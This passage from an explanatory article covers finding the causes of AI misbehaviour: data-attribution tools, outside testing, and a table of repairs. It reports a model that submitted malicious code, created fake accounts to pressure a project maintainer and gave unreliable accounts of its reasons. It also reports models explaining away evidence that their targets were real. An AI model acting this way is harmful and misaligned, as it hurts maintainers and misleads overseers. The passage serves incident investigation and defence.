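Models also learn from text that they do not copy, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that a text had no influence. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to examine a model's moral judgments and found little copied text. About 1% of the copied tokens were in the decision itself, and 86% were in the reasoning before it. Small changes to copied text can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source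 first than a method based on overlapping fingerprints.

The display can mislead too, because the tool joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the joined passage may not occur anywhere in the data. Its own tool, SimpleTrace, can also look up the whole output as a single passage.

### What outsiders can establish

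Outsiders can run many of the early tests without access to the training data. They can ask the same question hundreds of times, switch web search on and off, and compare dated versions if the provider still offers them. If a false claim appears only with search on, retrieved pages are the likely source. But a hidden prompt, saved notes or an unannounced update can spoil the comparison. Without xAI's logs, for example, nobody outside the company could fully check its explanation of Grok's extremist posts.

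Investigators with their own logs can go further. During a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Such experiments can show that a behaviour recurs and that a model's stated reasons are unreliable, but they cannot identify the training examples that caused the behaviour.

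Access to the training data may not reveal the cause either. In Anthropic's separate incidents, models explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic searched its own models and training records for the cause of this biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It found milder examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward them. Attribution has worked in other cases. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that, in 2025, Anthropic found certain datasets had led Claude to repeat details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI as if they were real.

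Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, argues that open data and intermediate versions of a model let researchers isolate a cause by experiment instead of guessing at it afterwards. A company that keeps its data secret can still give an outside investigator private access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examine transcripts and interview staff for an initial eight weeks.

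### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the tests point to | Main repair | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Change it or restore the last good version | Whether the behaviour also occurs without that prompt |
| A retrieved page or saved note | Drop the source and delete notes taken from it | Whether similar pages have the same effect |
| Examples or rewards in one training stage | Correct or remove them, then retrain from the version before that stage | Whether the result beats random removal |
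| Severe harm with no known cause or no reliable repair | Withdraw the model | Whether any copy is still in use |

A prompt can also serve as a stopgap for a fault in the weights. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company added an instruction against them to its programming tool. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. A stopgap is reasonable for odd metaphors but not for a backdoor, because it relies on the faulty model following the instruction.

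Retraining should start from a version of the model that had not yet seen the bad data because, as with junk text, further training may not undo the damage. If the fault predates the suspected stage, the developer has to go back further or add examples of the desired behaviour.

In the invented travel example, if 200 replays after the repair produced no abusive replies, the operator could be 95% confident that the rate of abusive replies in that conversation was below about 1.5%. That limit might be acceptable for rudeness, but it would not be for an agent that can delete a customer's files. The operator of such an agent, like the operator of a public bot, should withdraw the model first and restore it only after a repair has passed much larger tests.
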